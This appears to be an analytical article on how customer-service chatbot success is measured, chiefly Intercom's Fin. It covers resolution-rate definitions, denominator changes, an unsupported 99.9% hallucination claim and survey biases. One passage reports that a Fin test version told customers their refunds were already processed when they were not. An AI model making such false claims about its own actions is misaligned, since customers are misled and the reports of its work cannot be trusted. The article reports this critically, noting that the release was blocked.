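Klarna's claim of "no drop" is therefore more useful than "on par", provided the score covers everyone who contacted customer service. A company could do better still by randomly assigning incoming customers to AI or human agents and counting each customer in their original group.

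### What counts as a resolution

Businesses that sell customer service AI also advertise a resolution rate, the share of conversations that the AI settles without human help. Intercom, a software company that now calls itself Fin after its main product, advertises an average of 76% for the Fin chatbot. The company charges clients $0.99 per resolution.

Intercom counts a resolution as "confirmed" if the customer indicates that the answer helped, and as "assumed" if the customer leaves without asking for more help. The table shows how Intercom's rules apply to some common situations.

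| What happens | Does it count as a resolution? |
|---|---|
| The customer replies "That helped" | Yes, confirmed |
| The customer gets an answer, is frustrated and leaves | Yes, assumed |
| The customer asks for a person, but leaves without giving details that Fin is set to collect first | Yes |
| An employee steps in after Fin's answer, before the customer has asked for more help | Yes |
| Fin detects frustration and passes the customer to a person | No |
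| Fin asks a clarifying question and gets no reply | No |
| The customer later returns to the same conversation for more help | No, Intercom removes it from the count |

Therefore, customers who give up usually count as successes. The last rule corrects some of these cases, but it can miss customers who lose patience with the chatbot and phone or shop elsewhere instead.

Some Intercom clients dispute how it counts resolutions. In a 2025 post on Intercom's forum, *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*, bosbeest complained that Intercom counted and billed conversations as resolutions when staff had corrected Fin's wrong answers before customers could ask for a person. Another post, *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, checked the 16 conversations marked as resolved out of 40 that involved Fin, and found that Fin had not solved 9 of them. That lowers the resolution rate from 40% to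 17.5% (the post gives 12.5%, apparently an arithmetic error). These 40 conversations come from one annoyed client, so they can't show how common the problem is.

A competitor's study, *The AI resolution rate gap* (Jovanović, 2026), covers 29,003 conversations handled by Outlearn's support software. The AI closed 45.9% of them without human help and passed 5.7% to a person. The other 48.4% ended without either, typically because the visitor left. Counting all of those as resolved would raise the resolution rate from 45.9% to 94.3%.

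Intercom's rules would give a lower figure than that, because they exclude visitors who left before getting an answer. Outlearn's 45.9% counts conversations that the AI itself closed, so it doesn't measure customer satisfaction either. But the range is so wide that comparing vendors is nearly meaningless unless they treat silence the same way. Jovanović found that ten of twelve vendors published a resolution rate, but only three defined a resolution. One of the three, Zendesk, waits for 72 hours of inactivity and has an AI system check that the answer was relevant, according to its *About automated resolutions for AI agents*. That should exclude some useless answers, though a relevant answer can still be wrong.

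### A higher rate from the same conversations

In the summer of 2026, Intercom changed the denominator of its resolution rate from conversations in which Fin was active to those in which it had the chance to answer. In an example from Sher's *Update to Fin performance metrics*, Fin was active in 750 of a company's 1,000 conversations, had the chance to answer in 500 and resolved 250. The change raises the company's resolution rate from 33% (250 out of 750) to 50% (250 out of 500).

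Intercom argues that the new rate is a truer measure of Fin's performance, which is reasonable because Fin can't resolve a question it never receives. But a client can now raise the rate by keeping difficult topics away from Fin. Suppose the company in the example sends another 100 conversations straight to its staff, and Fin would have resolved 20 of them. Fin then resolves 230 out of 400, so the rate rises to 57.5% even though Fin helps fewer people. Intercom also reports an "automation rate", which divides resolutions by all conversations. In this example, it correctly falls from 25% to 23%.

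The change also makes Fin's resolution rates harder to compare over time. The average rate was 51% in October 2024, according to Fortune (2024), and 67% in March 2026, according to VentureBeat. By September 2026 Intercom was advertising 76%. Dropping about 12% of conversations from the denominator would raise 67% to 76%, and in Intercom's example the new formula drops a third of them. Fin probably improved as well, since Intercom introduced new models during 2026, but the headline rates don't show by how much.

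### The 99.9% figure

Intercom's product page, *You need more than a support chatbot, you need Fin AI Agent*, displays "99.9%" above the words "Fin's industry-low hallucination rate". Intercom presumably means that 99.9% of answers contain no hallucinations, though read literally the figure would mean that nearly every answer was one. The page has no definition, sample size or date for the figure.

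In 2024 Fortune reported the same 99.9% figure as Fin's "answer accuracy", which is a different claim. Fin's buyer's guide, *AI Customer Service Agent Accuracy*, lists a factual correctness of 95% to 99% for leading products and a hallucination rate below 1% for advanced ones. An accuracy of 99.9% would exceed the guide's range for correctness, so the figure is more likely to be the share of answers without hallucinations.

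The guide first describes a hallucination as plausible but incorrect information, and later tells buyers to flag any claim "not grounded in a source". Under the second definition, a chatbot that repeats an outdated refund policy from a help page has not hallucinated, because its claim has a source.

The guide recommends auditing at least 200 answers. By the rule of three, finding no hallucinations in 200 answers shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 1.5%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 answers with no hallucinations. Intercom has more than enough conversations for that, and it grades them with several AI models at once, sometimes calibrated against human labels. But if the models wrongly flagged one good answer in 1,000, those errors alone would produce a measured rate of about 0.1%.

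Intercom's newer claims compare models without giving the underlying hallucination rates, as do OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.5 Instant. VentureBeat reports 65% fewer hallucinations for Intercom's Apex 1.0 than for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Fin's *AI engineered for precision, speed, and reliability* advertises 16.5% fewer for Apex 2.0 than for Apex 1.0. Intercom advertised the same 99.9% in 2026 as in 2024, although it had changed models, so it may not have updated the figure.

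### Who answers the survey, and when

A satisfaction survey removes the need to guess what silence means, but only for the customers who fill it in. Suppose 10% answer and 85% of them are satisfied. The company doesn't know whether the other 90% are satisfied, so the true satisfaction rate across all customers could be anywhere from 8.5%, if none of them are, to 98.5%, if all of them are.

Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone cannot narrow the range. A company with a hundred times as many customers and the same response rate would have the same range. If 40% of customers answered, the range would be 34% to 94%.

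Following up with a small sample of non-responders helps much more. Suppose the company picks 200 of them at random, reaches them all by phone and finds that 60% are satisfied. Its estimate for all customers is then 0.1 × 85% + 0.9 × 60%, or 62.5%, with a margin of error of about 6 points either way. In practice, some won't answer. If only 100 do and 60 of those are satisfied, the share of satisfied customers among the 200 could be anywhere from 30% to 80%. Ignoring sampling error, overall satisfaction is then between 35.5% and 80.5%, which is still a wide range but half as wide as before.

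Satisfaction scores may depend heavily on how they are measured. In a testimonial on Intercom's product page, a client reports a score of 95% from customers' own ratings but 75% from Fin's automatic rating of its conversations. The two ratings may use different standards, but if the automatic one covered every conversation, some of the 20-point gap could also come from less happy customers who left no rating.

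Timing causes a separate error, which a perfect response rate would not fix. In 2024 Intercom tried giving Fin the full history of each chat instead of a summary. According to Fin's engineering blog, the chatbot started making promises it couldn't keep, such as telling customers that it had already processed their refund. A customer who has just heard that a refund is on the way will probably be pleased, and may well reply "thanks", which counts as a confirmed resolution. The customer will be disappointed only later, when the money doesn't arrive.

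Suppose 10% of customers get a wrong answer that they can't yet recognise, and 85% of customers are satisfied when the chat ends, whether or not their answer was right. If only 20% of the misinformed customers are still satisfied once they discover the mistake, overall satisfaction falls to 78.5%. The company would need to survey customers again later to measure this drop. Fin's guide suggests tracking repeat contacts for 24 to 48 hours, which is too short to catch mistakes about many refunds and deliveries.

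Intercom caught the false refund promises because its AI graders reported a significant rise in hallucinations. It blocked the release and spent about two months on a version that resolved more conversations and hallucinated less than the original.

### Randomised tests and outside evidence

That episode is part of a strong case for the vendors. Intercom replays a few thousand past conversations through the old and new versions of Fin, then runs an A/B test on live customers. With about two million conversations a week, a test on 1% of them would measure the resolution rate to within about 0.6 points after one week. Because the company assigns customers at random, both versions get the same mix of easy and hard questions. Non-response bias also largely cancels out in the comparison, unless the new version changes who answers the survey.

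Intercom acknowledges on its engineering blog that making a human harder to reach raises the resolution rate but lowers satisfaction, so it tracks both. The company says it has held back changes that clearly raised the resolution rate because they made conversations worse in other ways, such as poorer handovers to staff. Intercom earns money from each resolution, so it had a financial incentive to release those changes.

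The blog reports that over three years Fin's resolution rate rose from about 30% to 76% and its CSAT from 57% to 75%. (VentureBeat gives the resolution rate at launch as 23%.) The rise in CSAT is encouraging, because a chatbot that resolves more conversations is probably taking on harder ones, which should lower satisfaction. But the rise was not measured in a single randomised test, and Fin's clients and their customers changed over those years. If 10% of customers answered the surveys, an 18-point rise among them accounts for only 1.8 points across all customers, and any further change depends on those who didn't answer. These A/B tests also compare one version of Fin with another, so they cannot show whether customers would have been better off with a person.

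*As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) cites an IBM survey in which only one in four AI projects delivered the promised return, but that figure measures value to companies, not customers. *Money Talks* (2025), from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, reports a direct test on consumers. It compared AI-written answers about cash savings, delivered through a limited chatbot, with a traditional web page of questions and answers, and concluded that the way a firm introduces such a tool affects how well it works. Because the comparison group read a web page instead of talking to staff, the pilot doesn't show whether AI can match a human agent.
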